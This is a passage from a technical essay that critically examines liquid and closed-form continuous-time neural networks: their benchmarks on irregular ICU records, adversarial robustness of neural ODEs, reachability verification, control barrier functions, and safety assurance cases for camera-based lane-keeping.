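Rubanova and colleagues found that continuous time helped more with filling in missing measurements than with predicting deaths. When filling in measurements, their ODE-RNN had a 27% lower squared error than the best ordinary recurrent network. For predicting deaths, they considered the ODE-RNN and GRU-D about equal. They suggest that what happens between measurements may not matter when a network makes a single yes-or-no prediction from the whole record.

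### What "220 times faster" compares

Hasani and colleagues report that CfCs trained 160 times faster than the ODE-RNN and 220 times faster than "continuous latent models". The second figure compares the latent ODE's 22 minutes per epoch with the CfC's 0.1. The PhasedLSTM took about three times as long as the CfC, and the attention encoder took the same 0.1 minutes. The LTC, which the CfC was meant to speed up, took 0.5 minutes on this task, only about five times as long as the CfC.

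The ratios are imprecise because a time reported as 0.1 minutes could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15 minutes. The true ratio to the latent ODE could therefore be anywhere from about 150 to 440.

The training times for the comparison networks are identical to those in Shukla and Marlin's table, so Hasani and colleagues probably copied them. Shukla and Marlin ran their experiments on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card. If the CfC trained on a different card, the hardware could explain a threefold difference in training time, but hardly a 220-fold one.

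How much a solver slows a model also varies with the set-up. Shukla and Marlin's ODE-RNN took more than 20 times as long per epoch as GRU-D. Rubanova and colleagues found an ODE-RNN only 60% slower than a GRU, but they timed evaluation, not training.

Hasani and colleagues also copied baseline scores for the activity-recognition test from Rubanova and colleagues, but the two papers describe the data differently. The CfC paper describes 561 smartphone measurements per time step, while Rubanova and colleagues describe 12 position readings from tags on the belts, chests and ankles of five people. Both papers give 6,554 sequences, so the CfC paper may just describe the wrong data set. If the data did differ, the scores would not be comparable.

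### The low scores of the LTC

The LTC and Cf-S (the direct closed form, without the learned parts of the later CfC) did far worse than even simple recurrent networks at predicting deaths. This is surprising because continuous-time networks are supposed to be especially good at handling irregular data. Hasani and colleagues don't mention either score in their account of the test.

An artificial test in the preprint suggests a reason. The networks had to compute the XOR of a stream of ones and zeros, which means deciding whether the number of ones is odd. A single missed bit makes the answer wrong. When the bits arrived at regular intervals, the LTC and the CfC were both right every time. The researchers then merged runs of equal bits into single events, as they did with the pixels of the digits, so that the events arrived irregularly. The CfC still scored 99.4% and GRU-D scored 97.9%, but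 the LTC fell to 49.1%, which is about chance. The ODE-RNN did no better than chance on either version.

Hasani and colleagues attribute such failures to training signals that vanish or grow out of control as they pass back through many steps. A network can therefore be very hard to train on irregular data even if its equation accepts any time gap.

The LTC has a proof that its state stays bounded, but it performs poorly on the hospital records. The proof does not extend to the CfC, which performs well on them.

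### A flat line as a competitor

In *Physiome-ODE*, Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the hospital test sets are suitable for judging such networks. They studied forecasting, in which a network is given the first half of a record and predicts the measurements in the second half. They made a baseline from GraFITi, a network that represents a record as a graph, by removing the future time to be predicted from its inputs. This baseline's forecasts could therefore differ between patients but not change over time.

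The table shows the squared errors of this flat forecast, the unrestricted GraFITi, and the best of four networks based on differential equations:

| Test set | Best differential-equation network | Flat forecast | GraFITi |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2012 | 0.411 | 0.407 | 0.401 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.531 | 0.543 | 0.491 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.336 | 0.324 | 0.285 |

The flat forecast beat all four differential-equation networks on two of the three hospital datasets and came close on the third. Klötergens and colleagues suggest that the records leave out important influences. Nobody can forecast a patient's blood glucose, for example, without knowing what the patient has eaten.

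They therefore built a new benchmark from published biological models. From 208 models, they selected the 50 whose curves varied most, generated up to 2,000 series from each, added noise and deleted 80% of the observations at random. On these data, the differential-equation networks did much better. LinODEnet, which uses only linear differential equations, had the best average rank, 2.10, just ahead of GraFITi at 2.20. The flat forecast came fourth of six. Because differential equations generated all the data, the benchmark tests these networks under favourable conditions. It also did not include an LTC or a CfC.

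Some medical data are recorded at regular intervals. The PhysioNet Challenge of 2019, on the early prediction of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), uses hourly records, according to *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations* (2026). A network therefore has less to gain there from tracking elapsed time.

The CfC's hospital test also lacks a very simple baseline. *PYRREGULAR* (2025), a benchmark for classifying irregular series, includes LightGBM, a decision-tree method that ignores the order of events. It runs every method with default or recommended settings, so none benefits from extra tuning. Such comparisons should also include ordinary recurrent networks, since *Still Competitive* (2025) argues that they can be competitive on irregular data.

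### Other hospitals and other habits

A network for clinical use has to work on patients from hospitals that did not supply its training data. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) tested this with three databases, MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU. Data on how patients' measurements changed over time improved predictions across recording systems, periods and institutions. Data on what staff measured and when also helped, but less consistently. Its value was sensitive to changes in the timing and availability of measurements. Adapting the models to the new conditions recovered part of the lost performance.

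Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so a network can learn to raise its risk estimate because someone ordered a lactate test, whatever the result. In a hospital that tests every patient's lactate each morning, the order does not indicate how sick the patient is. The network that brakes because the brake light is on makes a similar mistake. A CfC takes elapsed time as a direct input, which makes such patterns easy for it to learn, so it would need testing in a hospital with different routines.

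False alarms also vary between hospitals. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) describes a pretrained, non-liquid network that reached an AUC of 0.857 on the PhysioNet 2012 records and 0.864 on eICU. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of warnings that are correct, was 0.544 on PhysioNet and 0.359 on eICU. Deaths are probably rarer in the eICU group, so a similar ranking of patients produces more false alarms for each correct warning.

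The PhysioNet AUC is also almost the same as the one Shukla and Marlin reported in 2021. The two studies may have divided the patients differently, but the similarity suggests that these 48-hour records may not allow much better predictions with any network.

The AUC does not measure calibration, which is whether predicted risks match actual rates. Halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, and so the AUC stays the same. A patient with a true risk of 60% could then get a prediction of 30%, and a doctor who treats only above 50% would not treat that patient. Hasani and colleagues measure performance on the hospital records only by AUC, so their results don't show whether a doctor could rely on the percentages a CfC predicts.

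Clinical researchers have begun to build on liquid networks. *Causal-Transformer with Adaptive Mutation-Locking for Early Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury* (2026) combines a closed-form network (CfC) with a transformer to predict a sudden loss of kidney function. It justifies using the CfC by citing the "tightly bounded" approximation, although that bound has little bearing on a CfC trained from scratch.

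*Development of an interpretable machine learning model and web application* uses a liquid network to predict low blood sugar in hospital patients who have a colonoscopy. The researchers expected it to match or beat established methods based on decision trees, such as XGBoost and random forests. The data are static, with no series of measurements over time, so any advantage would have to come from something other than the network's handling of irregular gaps between observations. The study design includes external validation on patients from outside the group used for development.

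### From predicting death to choosing a treatment

Even an accurate and well-calibrated prediction of death does not tell a doctor what to do. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death for everyone, but doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients:

| Patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 24 of 80 die (30%) | 10 of 20 die (50%) |
| Less ill | 1 of 20 dies (5%) | 8 of 80 die (10%) |
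| All | 25 of 100 die (25%) | 18 of 100 die (18%) |

A network whose only input is whether each patient received the drug will correctly predict more deaths among treated patients. A program that used this prediction to choose treatments would withhold the drug from everyone, and 60 of the 200 patients would die instead of 43. Giving everyone the drug would reduce the deaths to 35.

In the notation for interventions, the network has learned P(death | drug), the risk among patients who received the drug. Choosing a treatment requires P(death | do(drug)), the risk if the drug is given regardless of the doctor's usual reasons. A continuous-time network, like any other model, can estimate this second quantity from recorded data only under extra assumptions. The main one is that the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, which in this example means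 how ill each patient was.

Some researchers do use differential equations to study treatments. *Generative Modeling of Clinical Time Series via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who used neural ODEs to model how the body processes a drug. Neural ODEs offer an alternative to ordinary machine learning, which often fails on dosing schedules missing from its training data. Laurie and Lu used a neural ODE to model tumour growth and predict how long cancer patients would survive. *Observable Neural ODEs for Identifiable Causal Forecasting in Continuous Time* (2026) examines whether the data are enough to determine causal forecasts.

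The 2025 paper objects that the earlier models give a single forecast without any indication of its uncertainty. A stochastic differential equation adds a random term:

dz = f(z, t)·dt + g(z, t)·dW

Here z is the patient's hidden state, f sets its expected rate of change, and g scales the random disturbance dW. Simulating the equation many times produces a range of possible futures. A doctor could then see that two doses have the same expected result but one carries a greater risk of a very bad outcome.

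Forecasting the effect of a dose is different from choosing the dose. A controller that sets insulin doses changes the patient's glucose and therefore its own next reading, so its mistakes can build up, as they do in a steering network. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar before the next measurement arrives. Tests on stored records can't reveal these effects, because the recorded glucose reflects the doses the patient actually received.

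A system that only issues warnings still affects patients once doctors act on those warnings. If a warning leads to treatment that saves a patient, the record shows someone with alarming measurements who survived. A network retrained on many such records could learn that these measurements are harmless and stop giving the warning.

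## Provably safe: stability, verification and enforced limits

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many situations, more than any number of test drives could, as long as its assumptions hold in the real machine. One such proof for liquid networks shows that the state of a liquid time-constant (LTC) neuron stays within fixed bounds. The proof limits the values inside the network but does not establish where the car will go, which is what safety depends on.

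### How bounded steering leaves the road

Suppose a network's steering output is limited to curvatures between −0.02 and 0.02 per metre, so the tightest curve it can command has a radius of 50 metres. If the output sticks at 0.01 on a straight road, the car drifts sideways by about ½·0.01·s² after s metres. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. It starts to leave the lane after about 13 metres, or 1.6 seconds at 30 km/h, while the steering output stays at half its limit.

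A controller that measures its position will correct a steady drift, but the corrections can cause trouble of their own. Let e be the car's distance from the middle of the lane, θ its angle to the road, κ the curvature of its path and v its speed. The controller aims for a curvature of −k·e − c·θ, and its output lags behind with a time constant τ. For small angles, the whole loop is

de/dt = v·θ

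dθ/dt = v·κ

τ·dκ/dt = −κ − k·e − c·θ

The car settles in the middle of the lane only if c is greater than τ·v·k. With k = 0.02, c = 0.1 and a lag τ of 0.3 seconds, this holds up to 60 km/h. Above that speed the corrections come too late, and the car weaves more and more widely. Limiting the curvature to ±0.02 does not stop the weaving. The bound on the LTC's state doesn't include the car's speed or the road, so it can't be used to tell whether a loop like this is stable.

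### Lyapunov functions and contraction

Engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. For the equation dx/dt = −x, V = x² works, because its rate of change is −2x². If a disturbance of up to 0.1 in size is added to the right-hand side, V still falls whenever x is more than 0.1 from zero, so the state ends up within about 0.1 of zero.

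Finding such a function for a complicated machine is hard. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train one network to represent V and another to control the machine. Training penalises any sampled state where V does not fall fast enough. Samples can't show that V falls everywhere, so a second program divides the space of states into regions and computes bounds for each, splitting any region where the bounds are too loose. Wei and colleagues applied the method to six simulated systems, including a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a robot arm. The method needs an equation for the machine and a known limit on the disturbance, and the controller must receive the machine's true state.

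Contraction is a related property that concerns pairs of paths. A system is contracting if any two paths with the same input approach each other at an exponential rate. Consider two copies of an LTC neuron whose synapse opening f depends only on the outside input. The difference D between their states follows

dD/dt = −(w + f)·D

With w = 1, less than 37% of the difference remains after one second, so the effect of a bad starting state fades quickly. A neuron with a strong connection to itself can lose this property and have two resting values, although its state stays bounded.

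A contracting controller does not guarantee a stable loop either. Two copies of the lagging steering controller above converge at the rate 1/τ when they receive the same inputs, but the car weaves at 100 km/h.

### Attacks and misleading gradients

Early work suggested that neural ODEs are inherently resistant to attacks. *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019) reports that they withstood random noise and deliberately harmful changes to their inputs better than conventional convolutional networks did.

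The usual attack uses the network's gradient, which estimates how much the error would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker repeatedly shifts every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, keeping the total change within a limit. If the computed gradient is wrong, the attack fails even though some image within that limit would fool the network.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, first designed a network called SONet, built from differential equations that they proved stable. A second network, SOBlock, used such an equation only in the first layer of an ordinary residual network. They tested both on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, they trained a residual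 network on attacked images, which is the standard defence. The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified correctly:

| Network | No attack | Gradient attack, 20 steps | Gradient attack, 1,000 steps | CW attack | SPSA attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.4% | 61.6% | 24.3% | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| SOBlock | 91.6% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Residual network trained on attacked images | 76.3% | 45.2% | 44.7% | 39.8% | 66.0% |

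Against the 20-step attack, the stable networks beat the specially trained one and were also more accurate on clean images. That result does not hold in the last two columns, which cover the CW and SPSA attacks. CW uses a different measure of error, whose gradient is harder to obscure. SPSA uses no gradient from the network, only the output's response to random changes. With less information, SPSA should do worse than the 20-step attack, as it did against the residual network. Against SONet and SOBlock it did far better, which suggests that the 20-step attack had relied on misleading gradients.

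Huang and colleagues traced the effect to the numerical solver. With a solver that adapts its step size, a larger network containing SOBlock still classified 63% of the images correctly after 1,000 attack steps. With either of two fixed-step solvers, it classified none correctly. A plain neural ODE scored 13% with the adaptive solver and zero with the fixed-step ones. An adaptive solver's step sizes depend on the input, so a slight change to the image also changes the steps. When the solver's tolerance is loose, this can distort the gradient the attacker relies on.

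The stability proof did not prevent these failures because it guarantees only that sufficiently small changes to the input have small effects. It does not specify how small the changes must be, and the limit may be far below 0.031. In SOBlock, the proof also covers only the first layer.

In newer tests, little of the original advantage remains. *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025) compares networks that use the same kind of residual feature extractor. Averaged over five gradient attacks of two strengths, the accuracy of a plain neural ODE and an ordinary residual network differed by about half a percentage point or less on each of four image datasets.

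The same paper presents Zubov-Net, which learns a Lyapunov function for each class so that an image's state moves towards the point representing the right class. On CIFAR-10, Zubov-Net averaged 57% accuracy under the gradient attacks, compared with 41% for the plain neural ODE. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, with each pixel changed by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, Zubov-Net's accuracy fell to 7%. Two other stabilised neural ODEs scored 3% and 4%, and three networks trained on attacked images scored between 12% and 25%.

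More stability did not always help. When the researchers relaxed the training condition to let the Lyapunov function fall faster, average accuracy under noise and attack dropped from 65.7% to 64.3%.

Zubov-Net also comes with a formula for the size of change that cannot alter its answer:

safe change = (1 − W)/(L₁·L₂)

W is 0 at the centre of the right class's region and 1 at its edge. L₁ and L₂ are upper limits on how much the feature extractor and the Lyapunov function, respectively, can magnify a change. If W is 0.2 and the product of the two limits is 1,000, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.0008, or a fifth of one brightness level in a single pixel. The guarantee also requires training to bring one of the error terms exactly to zero, and the paper leaves the realistic case of a small remaining error to future work.

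None of these experiments included an LTC or a CfC. A CfC has no solver, and the 2020 driving NCP took a fixed number of solver steps, so adaptive steps could not make tests of either network misleading. But a steering network's convolutional head receives an altered image first, and it contains no differential equation. Making the controller more stable would not stop the head from producing the wrong features.

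### Everything one neuron can reach

Attacks can reveal ways a network fails, but they can't prove that there are no others. Reachability analysis aims to prove that the network can't fail by computing a set that contains every possible state.

Take an LTC neuron with w = 1 and A = 1 that starts at 0. Its input may fluctuate in any way that keeps f between 0.4 and 0.6. The equation is

dx/dt = −x + f·(1 − x)

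While x is below 1, a larger f always raises x faster. The highest path therefore has f = 0.6 throughout, and the lowest has f = 0.4:

highest x(t) = 0.375·(1 − e^(−1.6t))

lowest x(t) = 0.286·(1 − e^(−1.4t))

| Time | Lowest possible state | Highest possible state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.207 |
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.299 |
| 2 | 0.268 | 0.360 |
| Long run | 0.286 | 0.375 |

The state can never exceed 0.375, however the input fluctuates. The general bound for LTCs guarantees only that it stays below 1. If a state above 0.4 would trigger a dangerous command, this calculation rules out that command for every permitted input, which a thousand simulations with random inputs could not do.

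In a large network, a program usually can't determine which input produces the extreme, so it has to use looser bounds. Suppose it bounds the push f and the pull (1 + f)·x separately. The push is at most 0.6 and the pull is at least 1.4x, so x can't exceed 0.6/1.4, or 0.429. This bound is correct but too loose to rule out a state above 0.4, because it uses f = 0.6 in the push and f = 0.4 in the pull, although f can have only one value at a time.

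A sound analysis never leaves out a reachable state, but it may include states that the system can't reach. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe. The overestimate can also grow over time, because each step starts from the enlarged set left by the previous one. This growth, called the wrapping effect, can make the set too large to be useful.

Hasani and colleagues left open in 2022 whether the differential equation or the closed form is easier to verify. A program can calculate the range of a CfC's next state directly from a formula, without bounding a solver's errors. If f is between 0.4 and 0.6, g between 0 and 0.1 and h between 0.9 and 1, then after one second the state is between 0.54 and 0.68. But all three functions depend on the previous state, so the range can still widen from one observation to the next. The LTC's equation makes long-run limits such as 0.375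 easier to find. The closed form may well be easier to verify over a few observations and the equation over long periods, but settling this would require comparing them on the same task.

### Tubes with statistical guarantees

*GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that encloses all the paths of a continuous-time system in a tube. It builds on their 2021 work on stochastic Lagrangian reachability (SLR), the first reachability method designed for neural ODEs. The co-authors include Hasani, Rus and Grosu, who also worked on liquid networks.

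GoTube simulates the system from random points in a ball of possible initial states and measures how far each path strays from the central one. It then uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly neighbouring paths can separate, to estimate how much farther the unsampled paths could stray. *TubeDAgger* (2025) explains that GoTube estimates these constants statistically. The resulting tube contains all the paths with a probability the user chooses.

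Gruenbacher and colleagues include an example with their code in which a CT-RNN, the older kind of continuous-time network, controls the cart and pole. It covers one second in steps of 0.02 seconds, with an error probability of 5%. This is the chance that random sampling has produced a tube that is too narrow, not the chance that the pole falls over. A tube that is too narrow could leave out dangerous states.

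*TubeDAgger* uses such a tube to reduce how often an expert policy has to intervene while another controller learns by imitation. The tube encloses the states that the expert visits. A small chance of error matters less in this role than in a safety proof, because the tube only helps to organise training.

### Deterministic guarantees, and what they cost

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) object in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* that statistical bounds give no formal guarantee. Their tool, NNVODE, computes sets certain to contain every state the mathematical model can reach. It handles networks that mix differential equations with ordinary layers, including convolutional ones.

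They compared it with GoTube and two general reachability tools, JuliaReach and Flow*. The table shows the computing time for four of the problems, two of them with the controlled cart and pole:

| System | Time covered | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear spiral, two variables | 10 s | 106 s | 59 s | 47 s |
| Fixed-point attractor | 10 s | 140 s | 28 s | 7.5 s |
| Cart and pole | 0.1 s | 183 s | 3.2 s | 68 s |
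| Cart and pole | 2 s | 3,066 s | 36 s | 835 s |

Flow* failed to finish any of the nonlinear problems within two hours. GoTube was the slowest of the other three tools and usually produced the largest sets. Gruenbacher and colleagues, by contrast, report that GoTube substantially outperforms existing tools in speed, time horizon and scalability. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues caution that they are not experts in every tool and tried only three to five combinations of settings for each problem. However, JuliaReach did best overall, rather than their own tool, which makes it harder to attribute the result to bias.

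NNVODE took 14 minutes to analyze two seconds of the cart and pole's motion, even though the starting state was uncertain by only 0.0001. Adding variables also increases the computing time. On a model of a damped oscillator, the fastest of NNVODE's four methods took 34 seconds. With one extra variable it took 146 seconds, and with two it took 441, while the other three methods ran out of time. If each further variable tripled the time, fifteen more would take about 200 years.

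One case study by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues is an adaptive cruise control system, which has to keep a safe distance from the car in front. They used an ordinary neural network as the controller and described the cars' motion with three models, the original and two neural ODEs (one linear, one nonlinear) trained on simulated data. For each model, they proved that the distance stays safe under the stated starting conditions. The proof took 15 seconds with the original model, less than a second with the linear neural ODE and 17 minutes with the nonlinear one.

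This proof covers a whole control loop, unlike the bound on an LTC's state. But its continuous-time network, a neural ODE, predicts how the cars move and does not control them. If the real car brakes less sharply than the neural ODE predicts, the proof no longer applies. The controller also receives distances and speeds directly, so it doesn't have to interpret camera images.

They also tested networks that classify handwritten digits. For each of 50 images, they tried to prove that changing each pixel by up to two brightness levels out of 255 could not alter the network's answer. For the largest convolutional network, the proof succeeded on every image and took 29 minutes on average. A camera delivers 30 images a second, and each image used to steer the Prius contained 46,800 numbers, compared with 784 for a handwritten digit. The analysis would therefore have to take place before the car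 drives and cover every image the camera might deliver.

### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Newer programs handle larger systems. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, which has handled systems with up to 72 dimensions. DiffReach describes a set of states by a simple polynomial plus an interval guaranteed to contain the remaining error. For any neural networks in the system, it uses CROWN, a method that encloses a network's output between two linear functions. DiffReach allows only simple polynomials, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of variables, and a graphics processor can analyse many sets at once.

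DiffReach is fast enough to use while a robot is planning. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped object into position, in simulation and on real hardware. The planner compares possible movements by the planning objective and by the size of their reachable sets, so it can avoid a movement whose outcome is too uncertain. Shen and Chou also penalise large sets during training, which makes the networks easier to verify. The guarantee applies to the model of the robot and the object. If that model is itself a trained network, someone has to show separately that it matches reality.

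Another approach builds the network so that bounds are cheap from the start. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) writes a function as the difference p − q of two functions that never decrease. If the input is between a and b, then

p(a) − q(b) ≤ output ≤ p(b) − q(a)

Computing both limits takes only two passes through the network, but the limits can be loose. For example, with p = 2x, q = x and inputs between 0 and 1, the true output lies between 0 and 1, but the formula gives −1 to 2. The training method therefore minimises the distance between the limits. An engineer has to build the network in this form from the start, so the method can't verify an existing CfC.

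The experiments described so far don't include a CfC, and none of the proofs covers the full path from camera pixels to vehicle movement. DiffReach's controllers also have no memory, so each command depends only on the current state and a reference signal. To analyse a CfC, an engineer would have to treat its hidden state as part of the system, so a 19-neuron CfC steering a car described by four variables would give 23 variables in total. DiffReach has handled more than that, so such a proof looks feasible if the CfC receives the car's position and heading directly instead of images.

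### A limit that makes the car brake

An engineer can also leave the network unverified and restrict its commands. A control barrier function B is positive or zero in a set of safe states and negative outside it. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, give the condition that it has to meet. In every state where B is not negative, some available command must satisfy

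dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the set, B is zero, so the command must not let it fall any further. Farther inside the set, B may fall, but only at a limited rate. A system that starts inside can then stay inside indefinitely. Engineers describe such a set as control invariant.

Suppose a car travels at speed v towards a parked lorry at distance d and can brake at up to 5 m/s². It needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is

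B = d − v²/10

With α(B) = B, the condition limits the acceleration u to

u ≤ 5·(B/v − 1)

At 10 metres a second, the car needs 10 metres to stop, and the limits are:

| Distance to lorry | B | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 12 m | 2 m | −4 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s², full braking |

If the network commands zero acceleration at 30 metres, the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 12 metres, it replaces the same command with the nearest permitted one, braking at 4 m/s². The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously and the brakes respond immediately. A real filter that acts 30 times a second needs an extra margin, since the car travels 33 centimetres between corrections.

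The barrier function B is easy to write down for one car and one lorry, but not for a machine with many moving parts. Researchers therefore train neural networks to serve as barrier functions, and these networks must themselves be verified. Vertovec and colleagues do this by dividing the state space into small regions. In each region, they enclose the network, its gradient and the machine's equations between linear functions, and they subdivide any region where the result is inconclusive. They report that this works for larger networks than earlier methods based on general logic solvers, but it still needs an equation for the machine.

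### BarrierNet and invariant neural ODEs

In 2021, Wei Xiao, Hasani, Rus and colleagues introduced BarrierNet, which builds this kind of filter into the network. The network's last layer finds the permitted command closest to the one the earlier layers output. This last layer is differentiable, so training can adjust the earlier layers with the filter in place.

Training can also adjust how cautious the filter is. In the lorry example, the original filter, with α(B) = B, slows the car from 20 metres away, while α(B) = 2B would let it hold its speed until it was 15 metres away. A fixed setting is often more cautious than necessary, so BarrierNet learns to choose settings according to the surroundings. Xiao and colleagues tested it on merging traffic and on robots avoiding obstacles in two and three dimensions. They later added such a layer to camera-based driving networks, and a full-sized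 car followed its lane and avoided virtual obstacles and real parked cars.

Xiao, Hasani, Lechner, Rus and colleagues applied the same mathematics inside a neural ODE in 2023. They start from a requirement on the output and convert it into limits on the network's parameters or inputs. The neuron from the reachability example shows the principle. Its state can rise to 0.375, but suppose it must not exceed 0.3. The barrier function is B = 0.3 − x, and when x reaches 0.3, the condition becomes

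0.3·(1 + f) − f ≥ 0

so f must not exceed 0.429. If a program changes the input just enough to keep f below this limit whenever x reaches 0.3, the state can't go any higher. A set that the system never leaves is called forward invariant.

They tested the approach on models of physical motion, on learning shapes that must stay convex, and on collision avoidance for autonomous vehicles. They report that the networks met the requirements and could still generalise. In the physical models, the guarantee applies to the network's predictions. For example, it can prevent the network from predicting that a robot will pass through the floor, which makes the prediction more believable, but the network can still be wrong about where the robot will go.

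### The network's share of the safety

If the filter is valid, the car stops before hitting the lorry whatever the network commands. An LSTM, a network that always commanded full acceleration, or a program that picked commands at random would be just as safe as a well-trained network. Successful tests of a filtered car are therefore evidence for the filter and give no reason to prefer a liquid network.

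The network still determines how well the car drives. A poor one would rush towards every obstacle until the filter took over, which is uncomfortable for passengers. An engineer could compare a CfC with an LSTM by putting each behind the same filter and recording how often, and how strongly, the filter changes the network's commands. This would measure the network's own contribution, which a count of collisions would not show.

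Relying on the filter makes verification easier, because the braking rule fits on one line and requires no knowledge of how the network works. But the filter protects only against hazards that somebody has written down. A rule about the lorry ahead does not prevent the network from steering into a cyclist beside the car. Each further hazard needs its own barrier function, and commands that satisfy one may violate another.

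### When the car misjudges the distance

The braking rule also relies on an accurate measurement of the distance to the lorry. Suppose the car's camera always overestimates the distance by 3 metres. When the lorry is 12 metres away, the filter uses 15, calculates B as 5 and requires braking at only 2.5 m/s² instead of 4. If the network keeps driving as close to the limit as the filter allows, the car can still be moving at up to 5.5 metres a second, or 20 km/h, when it hits the lorry, even though every command satisfies the condition as the filter calculates it.

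If the error in a distance estimate can never exceed 3 metres, a controller can allow for it by subtracting 3 metres from every estimate. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe several barrier functions that include such margins. They point out that a suitable barrier function may not exist when errors are large. A car in a narrow street, for example, may have no command that is safe for every position consistent with its sensor readings.

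Lin and colleagues propose checking the whole loop instead. Their method, RoVer-CoRe, assumes the perception error always takes the most harmful value within its limits. It then works backwards from failure to find every starting state from which such errors could cause it. All other starting states are safe. Where the controller is too complicated to analyse exactly, the method uses bounds on the controller's output, so it may label some safe states as unsafe but not the reverse.

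One of their case studies is a camera-guided aircraft that taxis at 5 metres a second. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and in which direction it is pointing. A separate controller uses both estimates to steer:

sideways speed = 5·sin θ

turning rate = u

Here θ is the angle to the centreline and u is the controller's command. This proof comes closer than the others to verifying a camera-driven vehicle, but it does not cover the image network. Lin and colleagues replace the camera and the network with an estimate that equals the true state plus a bounded error. They argue that the error bounds can always be set wide enough to contain every error that occurs in use, though wider bounds make the result more cautious. They leave more realistic camera models, such as networks that generate the image for each position, to future work.

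Engineers therefore have to find out how wide the error limits must be. They can measure the largest error on a million test images, but the next image may show snow, glare or a runway marking that was not among them. This is distribution shift again, and a proof that assumes the error limit does not solve it. The liquid steering networks would be even harder to verify this way, because they turn images into steering without first estimating the car's position. The 32 features in the 2020 network have no agreed correct values, so engineers could not directly measure their error.

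Some perception errors have no useful limit. If the camera system misses the lorry completely, the filter has no distance from which to calculate B, so it lets the network's command to accelerate through unchanged.

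## Assured: what safety standards require and what is missing

Before a company sells a steering system, it has to make an argument about the whole vehicle, which engineers call an assurance case. The argument combines many narrower pieces of evidence, such as a braking filter, which deals with one hazard, or a lap of a test track, which covers one road. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes an assurance case as a structure connecting a claim such as "the system is safe" to verifiable evidence, assumptions and reasoning.

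### From a stated use to evidence

The developer begins by defining the use, because a claim such as "drives well" is too vague to assess. For example, the definition could be that the network "steers a car at 30 km/h in a marked lane on dry rural roads, in daylight, while a driver watches", which lets an assessor see which conditions are excluded.

The developer then lists the hazards. For a lane-keeping system, the main one is that the car leaves its lane. This might happen because the convolutional head misses the edge of the road, the controller reacts too slowly, a command arrives late or the steering motor breaks.

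Each hazard leads to requirements. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 km/h with its steering stuck at half the limit starts to leave its lane after about 1.6 seconds. If regaining control takes 0.6 seconds, the driver or a monitor has to detect the fault within one second. A driver who has watched an uneventful road for half an hour may well be slower than that, so the car probably needs an automatic monitor.

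The developer has to support every requirement with a test, an analysis or a proof. The developer also has to keep the safety case up to date once the cars are on the road, because cameras age, road crews repaint lanes, and engineers retrain networks.

The table sketches such a case for a lane-keeping CfC. The right-hand column shows what Hasani and colleagues' 2022 experiments and related work contribute to it.

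| Part of the case | Evidence it needs | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Limits on roads, speed, weather and traffic | A test speed and route, but no limits for use |
| Suitable training data | A check that the recordings cover the defined use | Three hours of varied rural driving, without such a check |
| Staying in lane | Lane departures counted over a sufficient distance | A completed route of 1 km |
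| Coping with disturbances | Departures counted in glare, rain and dirt | Saliency maps under pixel noise, and drone flights in new places |
| Commands on time | Worst-case running time on the car's computer | A fixed number of operations |
| Catching bad commands | Tests of an independent monitor | Tests of safety filters on other networks |
| Driver takes over | Trials with ordinary drivers | None; a safety driver supervised the test |
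| Safety in service | Monitoring, and rules for updates | None |

The researchers set out to compare networks and did not claim to have built such a case. But changing the neuron equation could not supply some of the missing parts, such as trials with drivers.

### How far a car has to drive

Suppose failures happen at random, at an average rate of r per kilometre. The chance of driving n kilometres without a failure is e^(−r·n). A test without failures is evidence against any rate that would make this chance very small. With 5% as the limit,

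e^(−r·n) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

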